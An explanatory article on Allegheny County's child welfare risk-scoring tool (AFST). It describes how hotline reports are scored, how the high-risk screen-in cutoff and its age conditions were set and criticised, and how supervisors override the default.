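# Mandatory screen-in cutoffs and supervisor overrides in child welfare risk scoring

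## How a hotline report becomes an investigation

Child protection agencies in the United States run telephone hotlines that take allegations of child abuse and neglect, called reports (or, in much of the research, referrals). Hotline staff either screen a report in, which opens an investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. About one American child in three comes into contact with the child protection system before turning 18, according to research cited by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Over the past decade, a small number of agencies have begun to score reports with a predictive model, a statistical formula that uses government records to estimate how likely a child is to experience some later outcome. At some hotlines, a report whose score passes a fixed cutoff is investigated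 unless a supervisor agrees to close it.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people, has worked this way since August 2016. Its Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) was the first automated model to support decisions in child protection and is the best documented. The county first called its rule for the highest scores a "mandatory screen-in" and later the "high-risk protocol". A supervisor could overrule it under both names.

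Much of the detail below comes from a paper by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the AFST under contract to the county and still work with the county on other projects, though it did not commission the paper. They are therefore well placed to describe how the process runs, but they have a stake in whether it works.

### The path of a report

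Suppose a teacher calls about a seven-year-old who keeps arriving at school hungry and in dirty clothes. State staff first sort the report into one of Pennsylvania's two legal classes. Child Protective Services (CPS) reports allege abuse as state statute defines it. General Protective Services (GPS) reports mostly allege neglect, where inadequate parental care may put a child at risk. The teacher's report would normally be classed as GPS. The state then passes it to the county's Office of Children, Youth and Families.

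State law requires an investigation of every CPS report, so the score that the software computes for these reports does not affect whether an investigation happens. The county has discretion over GPS reports, so a score can change who gets investigated only on those reports.

GPS reports are also more common. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted 79,725 of them from January 2010 to September 2019, or roughly 8,200 a year. They counted about 2,900 CPS reports a year from 2015 on, because the county had expunged earlier CPS reports. Their sample excludes families with an already active case, reports from truancy courts, and reports involving neither Black nor white children. Inadequate physical care appears in 29 percent of the GPS reports and a caregiver's substance abuse in 22 percent. The classes overlap somewhat, since 9 percent of GPS reports include physical maltreatment, the main allegation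 in CPS reports.

A county call screener handles the teacher's report. The screener gathers what the caller knows, looks up the family in the county's linked records, and runs the AFST, which usually shows a score from 1 to 20. For scores at the top of the scale, the software shows a high-risk notice instead of the number and sets the decision to "screen in". Under the low-risk protocol, it sets low-scoring reports on older children to "screen out". Both settings are defaults that stand unless someone changes them. The screener makes a recommendation, and an intake supervisor makes the final decision.

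If the supervisor screens the report out, the county may still point the family to community services. A screened-in report goes to an investigator in one of the regional offices, who visits the home, talks to people around the family such as teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. State law gives the investigator 60 days from receipt of the report to finish. During that time or afterwards, the investigator and the investigator's supervisor can open a case. A social worker may then monitor the family, or the family may receive services, which are voluntary for some families and compulsory for others. A court can also order the child's removal from the home, even during the investigation, if there are imminent and unresolved safety concerns.

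Of the GPS reports that staff screened in, 9.2 percent led to the removal of at least one child within three months.

Investigators and caseworkers do not see the AFST score. They also work in different buildings from the screeners and have little contact with them. The cutoff can therefore affect later events only by changing which families investigators visit.

### Screening before the score

Before August 2016, the screener in this example would have had most of the same information but much less help using it. The county had been linking its records in a Data Warehouse since 1998, so a screener could look up a child's earlier foster care placements or a parent's arrests. The county expected staff to review these records systematically, but it gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and had no way of checking whether they had looked. Rittenhouse and colleagues learned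 from screeners and supervisors that staff mainly relied on the child's age and the nature of the allegation.

Screeners also could not easily learn from experience, because they did not hear what happened to a family after they made a recommendation, whether or not the case went to an investigator. The rare exception was a death or near-death, after which staff might find out that someone had screened out a child in danger. They could therefore learn about mistaken decisions not to investigate, but not about investigations that found nothing. One might expect this to make screeners more cautious, although the paper does not test that.

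Supervisors already reviewed and approved screeners' recommendations before the county introduced the AFST in 2016, although descriptions of the tool tend to present supervisor approval as a safeguard that came with it. The county kept this review step and added a presumption in favour of investigating certain reports.

Staff screened in 44.4 percent of GPS reports from 2010 to 2019, which includes years before and after the tool was introduced. To support changing the old system, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cited an analysis in an earlier version of its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. That analysis found that staff had screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. The page does not define high or low risk. If the analysts ranked families with a predictive model, as seems likely, the figures measure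 how often staff disagreed with that model, and would be evidence of staff error only to the extent that the model was accurate.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The county asked for proposals in 2014, with support from the Richard King Mellon Foundation, and gave the contract to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The team included Emily Putnam-Hornstein, then at the University of Southern California, and researchers from Auckland and the University of California, Irvine. They considered several uses for the county's data before choosing hotline screening.

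For each child in the household, the AFST estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county screens the report in. The placement score is this estimate converted to the 1 to 20 scale. The model uses records on the alleged victim, other children, parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator. These records cover earlier reports and child welfare involvement, courts, jail, other county services and the child's birth record. The model does not use race as a predictor. For each report, the screener sees only the highest score of any child in the home.

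A removal is a decision that caseworkers propose and a judge orders. It is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for serious harm, because a child may suffer harm that no one ever notices, and a court may remove a child whom better services would have kept safe at home. The county's descriptions have blurred this distinction over time. Its earlier web page described the score as a prediction of out-of-home placement, while the current one, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as an estimate of the likelihood of "harm within two years".

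Version 1 of the tool, in use from August 2016, combined two models. One produced the placement score. The other predicted whether a child whose report the county screened out would be the subject of a new report within two years. The screener saw the highest score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' methodology report, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), gives an example in which an older child scores 12 on placement and 15 on re-referral, and a younger child scores 7 and 11. The screener would see 15 for this family, rather than the 12 it would have scored on placement alone.

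That gap mattered because, according to the methodology report, the re-referral model was less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect, the outcome the county most wanted to prevent. A neighbour or a former partner can report a family repeatedly without any child being in serious danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the later tool as predicting only removal.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services dates the rollout of Version 2 to December 2018, while Rittenhouse and her co-authors put it in November. The developers re-estimated the model's weights with LASSO, a regression method that discards predictors that add little. They updated the model again in January 2019 after a change in the available data. Version 3 was in place from July 2019 and was still the most recent when the three researchers wrote in April 2024. These changes complicate any study that spans several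 years, since a score of 18 may not mean the same thing in different versions. Rittenhouse and her colleagues therefore recalculated Version 3 scores for reports going back to 2013. This makes the years comparable, but the recalculated score sometimes differs from the one the screener saw.

The county has published an unusual amount about the tool. *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019), a packet of documents from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, contains an outside ethical review, a study of how staff responded to the tool, and an impact evaluation by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince later evaluated the LASSO version in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023).

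### What each kind of mistake costs

A screening decision can go wrong if a classifier marks a low-risk child as high risk (a false positive) or a high-risk child as low risk (a false negative). Moving the cutoff to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) define both terms in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, for which they interviewed parents and social workers about fairness in tools like the AFST.

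Nobody observes a child's true risk, so Rittenhouse and colleagues use foster care placement as a proxy. They count a report as a false negative if staff screened it out and a child on it entered foster care within six months, and as a false positive if staff screened it in and no child on it did. By these definitions, around four in ten GPS reports are false positives and between one and three in a hundred are false negatives, depending on the period and the children's race.

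When a report is a false positive, an official still visits the family's home and questions the child's teachers and relatives, who thereby learn that the county is investigating the household. The family may wait up to two months for the result, and removal remains possible throughout. It is unclear how much damage this does, and the three researchers write that they do not know the harms and benefits of an investigation. They argue that it probably harms high-scoring families less than it seems to, because some receive help at home that makes removal unnecessary. If so, some investigations counted as false positives did good. The argument is plausible, but it is based on what investigations can offer, and it would need evidence on what these families received and whether it helped.

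A false negative leaves a child in a home that deteriorates until the authorities remove the child, and in the worst cases the child dies first. Rittenhouse and her co-authors treat this as the graver error, and few people would disagree about any single case. The count of false negatives can be too low, because no investigator visits a family after a screen-out and continuing harm goes unrecorded unless somebody calls again. It can also be too high, because a placement five months later may have a cause that did not exist at the time of the first call.

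Because false positives are this much more common, the choice of cutoff depends heavily on how many unneeded investigations people are willing to accept to find one more child in danger, and that number cannot be calculated from the data.

### The tool and its imitators in 2026

Allegheny County still uses the AFST in late 2026. The county's current web page describes the score as support for professional judgement and mentions neither a cutoff nor a default. The earlier version of the page stated that allegations "must be investigated" if the score reached the threshold for "mandatory screen in". The latest county document that sets out the rules is *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (April 2024), by the county's Department of Human Services. It states that the high-risk and low-risk protocols set the default decision and that intake supervisors have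 discretion to override it "and do so regularly", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier "must". The county may have adjusted the cutoffs since then.

Oregon halted its use of a screening algorithm after concerns about its effect on Black families, and California dropped plans for one partly for the same reason. The federal government now wants more agencies to try these tools. The Administration for Children and Families, the part of the federal health department that funds child welfare programmes, put hotline screening first among the uses it lists in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). In May it announced $6 million for pilots at ten state, territorial or tribal agencies over three years. Its funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026, HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037), requires applicants to explain how they will set and evaluate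 risk thresholds, "including opportunities for clinical overrides". The notice treats overrides as a normal part of such a system and leaves each agency to work out its own.

StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists the recipients as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation. Work is due to begin on September 30. Alex Adams, who heads the federal agency, told StateScoop that the funded projects focus on "decision support, not decision making". A default does not fit neatly into that distinction, because it makes a decision that staff must then undo. Some of the pilots will use models to triage hotline calls, but StateScoop does not report whether any will attach a default to a high score.

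## How the cutoff is set and which reports it catches

The AFST turns each child's predicted probability into a score and reduces the scores on a report to a single result before the county's cutoff applies. Both steps therefore affect which families the cutoff reaches.

### From a probability to a label

The score ranks a child's predicted probability against past records. The developers took one record for each child on each report from 2010 to 2014, sorted the records by predicted probability and divided them into twenty equal groups, called ventiles. A score of 20 means the child's probability would have fallen in the top 5 percent of those records, and a score of 18 or more means it would have fallen in the top 15 percent.

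The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' methodology report for Version 2 describes a test on past reports that staff had investigated. About 55 percent of the reports with a child scoring 20 led to a placement within two years, so a score of 20 does not mean that removal is nearly certain. Because the dividing lines between scores come from old records, more than 15 percent of children could score 18 or above in a later year without anyone moving the cutoff.

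In Version 1, the screen showed the highest score from either the placement or the re-referral model. But Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) explains that the mandatory label depended only on the placement scores. The department's 2024 summary of research gives the cutoff as 18.

A report could therefore show a 20, the highest possible score, and carry no label. Suppose the older child in the county's two-child example had scored 20 for re-referral instead of 15. The screen would have shown 20, but the software would have set no default because the highest placement score would still have been 12. For another family with a placement score of 18 and lower re-referral scores, the screen would have shown 18 together with the mandatory alert.

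Reports without the mandatory label went into a high, medium or low category according to the highest score from either model. In the historical data in the 2017 report, the high group was more likely than the mandatory group to have a new report within two years (55 percent compared with 47 percent) but less likely to enter care in that time (9 percent compared with 22 percent).

Version 1 also ignored what the caller was alleging, and the county told screeners in training that the score reflected only a family's history. A minor complaint about a family with a long record could trigger the label, while a more worrying one about a family with little history might not. The developers added the type of allegation to the model in Version 2.

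According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), a report gets a score only if the county has more than basic details, such as age and address, on at least one person in it. A report on a family that is new to the county's records gets no score, so the cutoff cannot apply to it.

### Why the cutoff uses high placement scores

The county's leaders gave the highest priority to children who die or nearly die from maltreatment. Pennsylvania calls these deaths and near-deaths Act 33 events, after the law that requires a review of them. There were too few to train a model on, since the developers found only 21 children who had been on a report more than 50 days before such an event. Staff had screened out ten of them. The developers trained the model on placements instead, and the cutoff was meant to catch as many Act 33 children as possible.

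On past data, the mandatory label would have covered 60 of 123 Act 33 children (49 percent) while applying to 24 percent of reports. A random selection of the same size would have caught about half as many. This is weak evidence that the label gives advance warning, because the 123 include children whose injury came before the report or at the same time. The 2017 report acknowledges this and treats the children as stand-ins for high-risk families. The developers could score only 18 reports that came more than 50 days before an event. Half of these scored 15 or higher, so at most nine could have scored 18 or higher.

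A cutoff of 1 would have caught every child with a score, so the aim of catching as many of these children as possible could not have determined the cutoff alone. The developers also argued that society should want fewer investigations, other things being equal, because an investigation can harm a family. Setting the cutoff at 18 meant judging how many investigations were worth accepting to reach more of these children.

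A more general worry was that a model trained on placements might predict the agency's decisions without identifying which children are in danger. To check this, the developers linked reported children to the records of Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Physical assaults led to hospital visits for 3.14 percent of children whose highest placement score was 20 and 0.18 percent of those whose highest score was 1. For self-inflicted injuries, the figures were 0.65 and 0.03 percent. The rates for accidental falls, which probably depend less on how adults treat a child, differed much less, at 5.25 and 3.79 percent.

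These comparisons between the top and bottom of the scale support the ranking, but they would look much the same whether the cutoff were 16 or 19. A later test in the Version 2 methodology report is more relevant to the rule because it compares high-risk reports with all the others. In the high-risk group, the odds of a later hospital visit were 1.46 times as high for an abusive injury and 1.71 times as high for a suicide-related visit.

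As a placebo, the developers ran the same test on cancer, which should be unrelated to maltreatment. The odds ratio was 1.23, which was not statistically distinguishable from no link. Among non-Black children, though, the ratio was 1.68 and statistically significant, so something other than maltreatment, such as how often families use this hospital, may account for part of the pattern.

The developers also checked the scores against Act 33 events. A rise of ten percentage points in the predicted chance of placement was associated with a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the chance of an event, which is about half the average chance of 0.1 percent in the data. As before, some of those events had already happened when the report came in.

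A county could set a default with a simple rule instead of a model, and the developers compared the model with four such rules. Reports on families with at least two other reports in the previous year made up 21 percent of the total, and 15 percent of them led to placement within two years. Among the 21 percent of reports with the highest model scores, 27 percent led to placement. The model also did better than rules based on who made the report or on the child's age. These results are a good reason to use the model over the four rules, though a county could write a better rule than any of them.

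Allegheny County also kept some simple rules alongside the AFST. Before the tool, staff could not screen out a GPS report involving a child aged six or under without a field screen, a preliminary check on the child's safety. When it introduced the tool, the county lowered that age to three. It also required a field screen for a family's fourth report within two years if nobody had investigated the earlier ones, and for reports involving children schooled at home or online.

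### The high-risk and low-risk protocols

Version 2 dropped the re-referral model, so the displayed score and the label both came from the placement model. The developers gave two reasons that bear on the cutoff. Screening staff did not think reports with high re-referral scores were the ones that most needed investigating, and the hospital data suggested that those scores added nothing to the placement scores.

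The county also added an age condition to the rule for high scores and created a rule for low ones. Published accounts of the rules differ slightly. The table follows the county's methodology reports where they give a rule, and Rittenhouse and colleagues for the 2019 change.

| Period | Default is to investigate | Default is to close the report |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Any child has a placement score of 18 or more | No rule |
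| Late 2018 to October 2019 | Highest score is 18 or more, and at least one child is aged 16 or under | Highest score is 10 or less, and every child is aged 12 or over |
| From October 2019 | As before | Highest score is 12 or less, and every child is aged 7 or over |

The sources differ mainly on whether the high-risk protocol covers 16-year-olds. The Version 2 methodology report defines the rule as covering reports with a child "age 16 years or younger", and the developers used that definition in their tests. But the notice on the screener's display reads "Children Under Age 16", and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives the same limit in its 2024 summary. The difference matters only to families whose youngest child is 16. Under either wording, a report can show a 20 without the label only if no child is within the age limit.

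Rittenhouse and colleagues give the limit for the original low-risk protocol as a score below 11 in their main text and below 10 in a footnote. The county also defines it as below 11.

In the developers' test, the original low-risk protocol applied to only 4.1 percent of the reports that staff had investigated. A child entered placement within two years in 7.6 percent of the reports it covered, and these made up 1.5 percent of all reports that ended in placement. One child below the age limit ruled a family out. The change in October 2019 made many more families eligible by admitting households with primary school children. The new age limit still excludes children aged six and under, whom the old field-screen rule protected because most deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment occur at those ages.

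The two protocols make it easier to add an investigation than to avoid one. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one.

### How the family maximum widens the cutoff's reach

A score of 18 marks the top 15 percent of children, but the developers expected the high-risk protocol to cover 24 percent of reports. Most of the difference comes from using the highest score in the family for each report.

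Suppose that 15 percent of children score 18 or more. A report on one child then gets the label 15 percent of the time. For a report on three children, the answer depends on how similar siblings' scores are. If siblings always have identical scores, taking the highest one changes nothing, and the report still gets the label 15 percent of the time. If their scores are independent, each child has a 0.85 chance of falling below the cutoff, and the chance that at least one child reaches it is

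1 − 0.85³ = 1 − 0.614 = 0.386, or about 39 percent.

On the same assumption, the figure is 28 percent for two children and 56 percent for five.

In real cases, the scores of children on the same report are correlated but not identical. Siblings often share parents, and the model uses the same parents' jail records and earlier reports for each of them, which makes their scores more alike. But siblings differ in age, time in foster care and whether the current report names them as a victim. A single child's score averages 10.5 by construction, while in the county's past data the highest score on a report averaged between 13.0 and 13.5 in every year from 2010 to 2016.

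Large families are therefore more likely to get the label, even if each of their children is at no greater risk than an only child. One argument for this is that an investigator visits a whole household, and a household with five children has more children who might be in danger. But the highest score is a crude measure of a household's risk. A family with three children who each score 17 may well be more likely to have a child removed than a family with one child who scores 18 and two who score 3, yet only the second family gets the label.

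The same step makes it harder for a report to qualify for the low-risk protocol. Half of all children score 10 or less. If siblings' scores were independent, all three children would score that low in only one in eight reports involving three siblings.

### What moving the cutoff would change

Each score covers a twentieth of the past records, so moving the cutoff by one point adds or removes about 5 percent of children. The effect on reports can be larger. The table shows how often a three-child report would get the label at different cutoffs, under the same two assumptions.

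| Cutoff | Children at or above it | Three-child reports, identical scores | Three-child reports, independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 20% | 20% | 49% |
| 18 | 15% | 15% | 39% |
| 19 | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% | 14% |

In the developers' test of Version 2, a high-risk protocol with a cutoff of 18 would have covered 238 out of every 1,000 past reports that staff had investigated. At least one child entered placement within two years in about 113 of those 238 reports, and no child did in the other 125. The protocol would have missed about 98 other reports that also ended in placement. These counts are calculated from a table in the Version 2 methodology report, whose text gives slightly different percentages. The placement rates would have been lower if the test had included reports that staff screened out.

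Lowering the cutoff would catch some of those 98, but the extra investigations would be less likely to involve a child who later enters care. In the Version 1 data, placement within two years was less than half as common in the high group as in the mandatory group.

Raising the cutoff would spare some families an investigation, but the default would then cover fewer of the reports that are followed by a placement. Staff might still investigate those reports, because they decide whether to screen in reports below the cutoff. Before the tool existed, they screened in 49 percent of the reports that Version 1 would have classified as high. The harm from a higher cutoff therefore depends on how well staff choose among the reports that the default no longer covers.

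The cutoff also determines how much work reaches supervisors. The hotline received 11,751 GPS reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. If 24 percent of these crossed the cutoff, that would be about 2,800 a year, or nearly eight a day. Most would have led to an investigation anyway, as staff had screened in 75 percent of the mandatory group before the tool was introduced. For the remaining 700 or so reports a year, the default would call for an investigation where staff would previously have screened the report out. Each would lead to either an additional investigation or a supervisor's override, and a lower cutoff would produce more of both.

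The 75 percent figure fits the 2019 statement by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services that staff used to screen out one in four of the highest-risk children. The department also said that staff screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, but the figure for Version 1's low group in the same data is 24 percent. The county presumably defined the lowest-risk cases differently.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that once Version 2 was in use, staff became substantially more likely to screen in a child on a high-risk GPS report, and the average score of investigated children rose. But the chance that the county accepted an investigated child for services fell by 8 percentage points, which would be surprising if the rule were sending investigators to families in greater need. The evaluators warn that other policy changes may explain part of the fall, because it also occurred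 on CPS reports, where the score plays no role in screening. In its 2024 summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services calls the evidence on case openings inconclusive, since Rittenhouse and her co-authors found an increase.

In early 2017 the developers thought they had found a model that could catch more children without changing the number of reports above the cutoff. With about a quarter of cases flagged, the existing regression model caught 58 percent of the children who later entered placement, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught 77 percent. The developers recommended adding a second flag based on the random forest.

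By 2019 most of that advantage was gone. The random forest caught 57 percent of the reports that ended in placement, and the LASSO model caught 54 percent while flagging slightly fewer reports. The developers had since noticed that their earlier tests put some children in the data used to build the model and their siblings in the data used to test it. This made the original model look more accurate than it was, and it probably inflated the random forest's apparent accuracy even more, because such a flexible method can pick up details that siblings share. The county chose LASSO, which is easier to maintain and check.

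### Criticism of the scale and the family score

*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union, is the most detailed criticism of these choices. They obtained the model's weights and nearly the same records the developers had used to build Version 2. They tested the weights in use in July 2021, which they call Version 2.1, although Rittenhouse and her co-authors date Version 3 to 2019. They mainly argue that choices developers treat as technical are policy decisions, because the choices determine which families the county investigates.

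They object first to the scale. A score of 20 sounds like near certainty, but it means only that a child ranks in the top 5 percent of old records. They cite a 2018 paper in which Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, including some of the tool's developers, call the use of ventiles "not a principled decision". The objection is strongest for reports without a label, where the screener sees the number. On a high-risk report, the screener sees only the notice, which doesn't show whether the family scored 18 or 20.

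Gerchick and her colleagues argue that the family maximum makes families "risky by association". They imagine a report on three children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The report names only the five-year-old as a victim. The software could show the screener all three scores, or only the victim's score of 5. Under the county's rule, it shows a high-risk notice for the whole family because the 15-year-old scored 18, even though the caller may not have mentioned that child.

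The developers said they scored every child because staff must assess all the children in the home, and because frontline workers had told them that the choice of which child to record as the victim is somewhat arbitrary. A parent's drug use, for instance, affects every child in the household. This is a fair reason not to rely on the named victim's score. But as the ACLU points out, a policy of assessing every child does not determine how to present the scores. The software could show all three, so the screener would know which child had triggered the default.

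In its audit, the ACLU also questions how the developers measured accuracy. They mostly tested whether a child's score predicted that child's removal, but the county acts on one result per household. When the ACLU measured performance by household, some results were worse, with more false positives and a larger gap between Black and non-Black families. The criticism is right about most of the published figures. The exception is the Version 2 methodology report's test of the high-risk protocol, which counts whole reports and is the most important test for the cutoff.

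The choice of data can also change which families score above the cutoff while barely affecting measured accuracy. Gerchick and her colleagues rebuilt the model without juvenile probation records. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed above one who was not, fell from 0.739 to 0.737. But the share of families with a probation record who received the high-risk label fell by more than 10 percent. Because the two models were almost equally accurate by AUC, the county needed some other reason to treat those families as higher risk.

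The audit opens with a phrase from a footnote in the 2017 report, where the developers call a threshold "rather arbitrary". They used that threshold to choose which variables went into the model. The cutoff of 18 is separate, and the developers gave reasons for it.

The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when it published. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has since replied to critics in more general terms, arguing in its 2024 summary that predictive models are more accurate than the manual checklists most agencies use, and that screeners and supervisors keep their discretion in every case. It describes the protocols as policies that have changed over time, "driven by leadership" and informed by frontline staff and the county's own analysis.

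That comes close to accepting that the thresholds are policy decisions. The remaining dispute is about who should have a say in them. The audit's complaint is that the county set them without meaningful democratic oversight. The county can cite six community meetings about the project. It invited more than 30 groups, including the ACLU, to three of them, which it says covered the work to date, the timeline and the results.

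## What it takes to override a high score

Suppose the teacher's report about the hungry seven-year-old concerns a family that neighbours have reported several times before. The father has been in jail, and the child scores 19, so the default is an investigation. But the teacher has told the screener that the mother lost her job last month and that the school has put her in touch with a food bank. The screener thinks the county should close the report.

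### The steps for one flagged report

The screener does most of the work on a report before seeing the score. According to the Version 1 methodology report (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), the screener takes the call, searches the family's records and rates the family's risk and safety, and only then runs the AFST and consults the supervisor. The department says a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes to process.

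The screener may be unable to change the ratings after seeing the score. One staff member surveyed for Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), a county-commissioned evaluation of the rollout, suggested that the rating boxes should not lock at that point. If they still lock, the file preserves what the screener thought before the default appeared. Low ratings would support closing the report in this example. The lock also stops a screener from lowering the ratings afterwards to justify an override, or raising them to agree with the score.

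Screeners also cannot avoid the default by not running the tool. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), staff must generate a score before they finalise a screening decision, and screeners cannot alter the score.

Staff can run the tool late, however. In late 2017 the hotline was short of staff and calls were rising, so screeners began sorting reports into three piles by how serious the allegations sounded. Some reports in the least serious pile turned out to have high scores when staff ran the tool a week or two later. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services admits it had no monitoring in place and was lucky to notice. It has since given supervisors a way to track how long each report waits for a score and a decision. A two-week wait also cuts the investigator's 60 days to about 46.

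For the family in the example, the screen shows the high-risk notice instead of the family's score of 19, and the software sets the decision to "screen in". If the screener agreed, the supervisor could approve the investigation and no one would have to justify it. This screener recommends closing the report instead.

The supervisor then considers what the caller said, the screener's other findings, the tool's result and the recommendation. If the supervisor leaves the default in place, an investigator will visit the family. To close the report, the supervisor must override the default and justify the decision in writing.

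The county requires a field screen for children aged three or under, so staff would have to check on a toddler in this household before closing the report. They can also order a field screen on other reports when they need more information. This gives them an option between closing a high-risk report based on a phone call and opening a full investigation.

Under Version 1, staff seldom used that option. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the hotline received about 1,000 GPS reports a month and sent about 10 percent of them to the unit that handles field screens. Staff said they sent 16 percent of those cases because they wanted more information, which is roughly 16 reports a month across all scores.

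### Grounds, deadlines and records

Allegheny County leaves the grounds for an override almost entirely to the supervisor. Its Department of Human Services states in its frequently asked questions that supervisors may override "at their discretion". Hornby Zeller Associates add only that other factors must "warrant that decision". Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 edition of the county's questions and answers lists acceptable reasons, reason codes or a time limit for an override. Staff may have more detailed internal instructions.

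A supervisor's written reasons for an override might resemble screeners' complaints about the tool. Some screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates that the score could not take account of services that were already improving a family's situation, or that it relied on information that needed updating. Whether services are already helping is a judgement about the present that the records cannot settle, whereas outdated information is a fault in the data that the county could correct and that might affect other families too. Without standard codes for these reasons, someone would have to read the written justifications to tell how often each occurs.

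The Allegheny County Department of Human Services states that overrides "are documented and reviewed", but does not say who reviews them, whether the review happens before the report closes, or what follows if the reviewer disagrees. Child welfare leaders do receive monthly quality reports on the tool. In April 2024, the department still listed tailored feedback to screeners on their overrides as a future task, so reviews before then probably did not regularly teach staff which overrides had been sensible.

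An override applies only to the current report. The score stays at 19, and if the teacher calls again in the spring, the tool will calculate a new one. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the model counts earlier reports, whether or not the allegations were substantiated, until state rules require the county to expunge them. The closed report can therefore probably affect the family's next score, and another supervisor may have to consider the same default for a family with a longer history.

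### What "mandatory" meant

Under Version 1, the screen for a family like this one displayed the words "Mandatory-screen in", but the county had already decided that the label would not bind supervisors. In the Version 1 methodology report, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services states that screeners "would be required to accept" these reports for investigation, then adds in the next sentence that supervisors can override the requirement.

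On that reading, the screener had to follow the label, but the supervisor did not. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives the label a weaker meaning in a footnote to its impact evaluation summary. The department writes that the flag does not require either the screener or the supervisor to screen a report in, and only "implies that this would be the default action". The difference matters little in practice, because a screener who disagreed with the flag could always take the matter to a supervisor.

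In its answers to the public, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that a "mandatory screen-in" score does not always mandate an investigation. It puts the term in quotation marks throughout and explains in a footnote that it does so because supervisors may override the score.

Before the launch, trainers told staff in a three-hour session that the tool did not dictate the response to any report and that they could still screen out reports with high scores. According to Hornby Zeller Associates, one administrator had worried that the rule would force investigations even when nothing the caller said suggested a need for one. A supervisor can use the override to prevent such an investigation.

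The word "mandatory" was a poor description of the rule, which was only a default. A screener who half remembered the training would see "mandatory" on the screen, but the explanation of what it meant was in a footnote to a document for the public. In Version 2, the county changed the label to "High-Risk Protocol", which does not suggest that an investigation is compulsory.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it chose defaults, which it calls "nudges", out of concern that the score would have too much power over decisions. Because staff can undo a default, it gives the score less power than a binding rule would. But it gives the score more power than showing it with no default, as the county does for most reports.

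### What the rule adds to ordinary supervision

Supervisors made the final screening decision before the AFST existed, but accounts differ on how much say screeners had. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners made recommendations that supervisors reviewed and approved. Hornby Zeller Associates interviewed 12 screeners and 8 supervisors in July 2016, just before the launch, and describe a smaller role for screeners, who collected information and often gave their opinion while the supervisor decided. The county's own impact evaluation summary matches the Hornby Zeller account.

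If the interviews are right, the county gave screeners more say when it introduced the tool, because they now had to recommend a decision for the supervisor to approve or change. One of the administrators' stated goals was to have more people make screening decisions. For the highest scores, though, the county set a preferred recommendation.

Because so much changed in August 2016, comparing the hotline before and after that date does not isolate the effect of the rule. The effect is easier to see in two similar reports that arrive on the same afternoon under Version 2, both about a seven-year-old, with scores of 17 and 18. The same screener handles both, and the same supervisor makes the final decision. The 17 is shown on a bar that runs from green to red, and the county makes no recommendation. If the screener and supervisor both think the report should be closed, the supervisor approves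 the screener's recommendation as usual. The 18 is not shown, and the default decision is "screen in". To close that report, the supervisor has to override the default and write down why.

The rule therefore favors investigation and makes screening out a high-risk report take extra work. Staff must decide whether to screen an ordinary report in or out, but the software screens in a high-risk report by default. The county's intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. If a supervisor is busy or undecided and leaves the default in place, the county sends an investigator to the family.

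The burden of writing a justification is harder to judge, because the county does not publish examples and one might be two lines or a page. Even two lines leave a record of the supervisor's reasoning that could be examined if the child later comes to harm, and supervisors may worry about that more than about the effort of writing.

### Who makes the decision

County documents mostly describe supervisors overriding the tool, which makes the supervisor sound like the person who disagrees with the score. But Rittenhouse and colleagues write that closing a high-risk report requires a supervisor's explicit approval, which suggests that a screener disagrees and needs permission.

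When a screener proposes closing a high-scoring report, the supervisor carries out the override by agreeing. If the supervisor refuses, the investigation goes ahead and no override takes place. Supervisors may change any recommendation, so they can also override a default that the screener was content to follow.

The decision therefore belongs to the supervisor, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services states that supervisors are the only caseworkers who make screening decisions. But according to a note in the 2019 edition, the screener and the supervisor share the discretion to screen out these reports, and the feedback plan in the department's 2024 summary refers to situations in which screeners override the algorithm.

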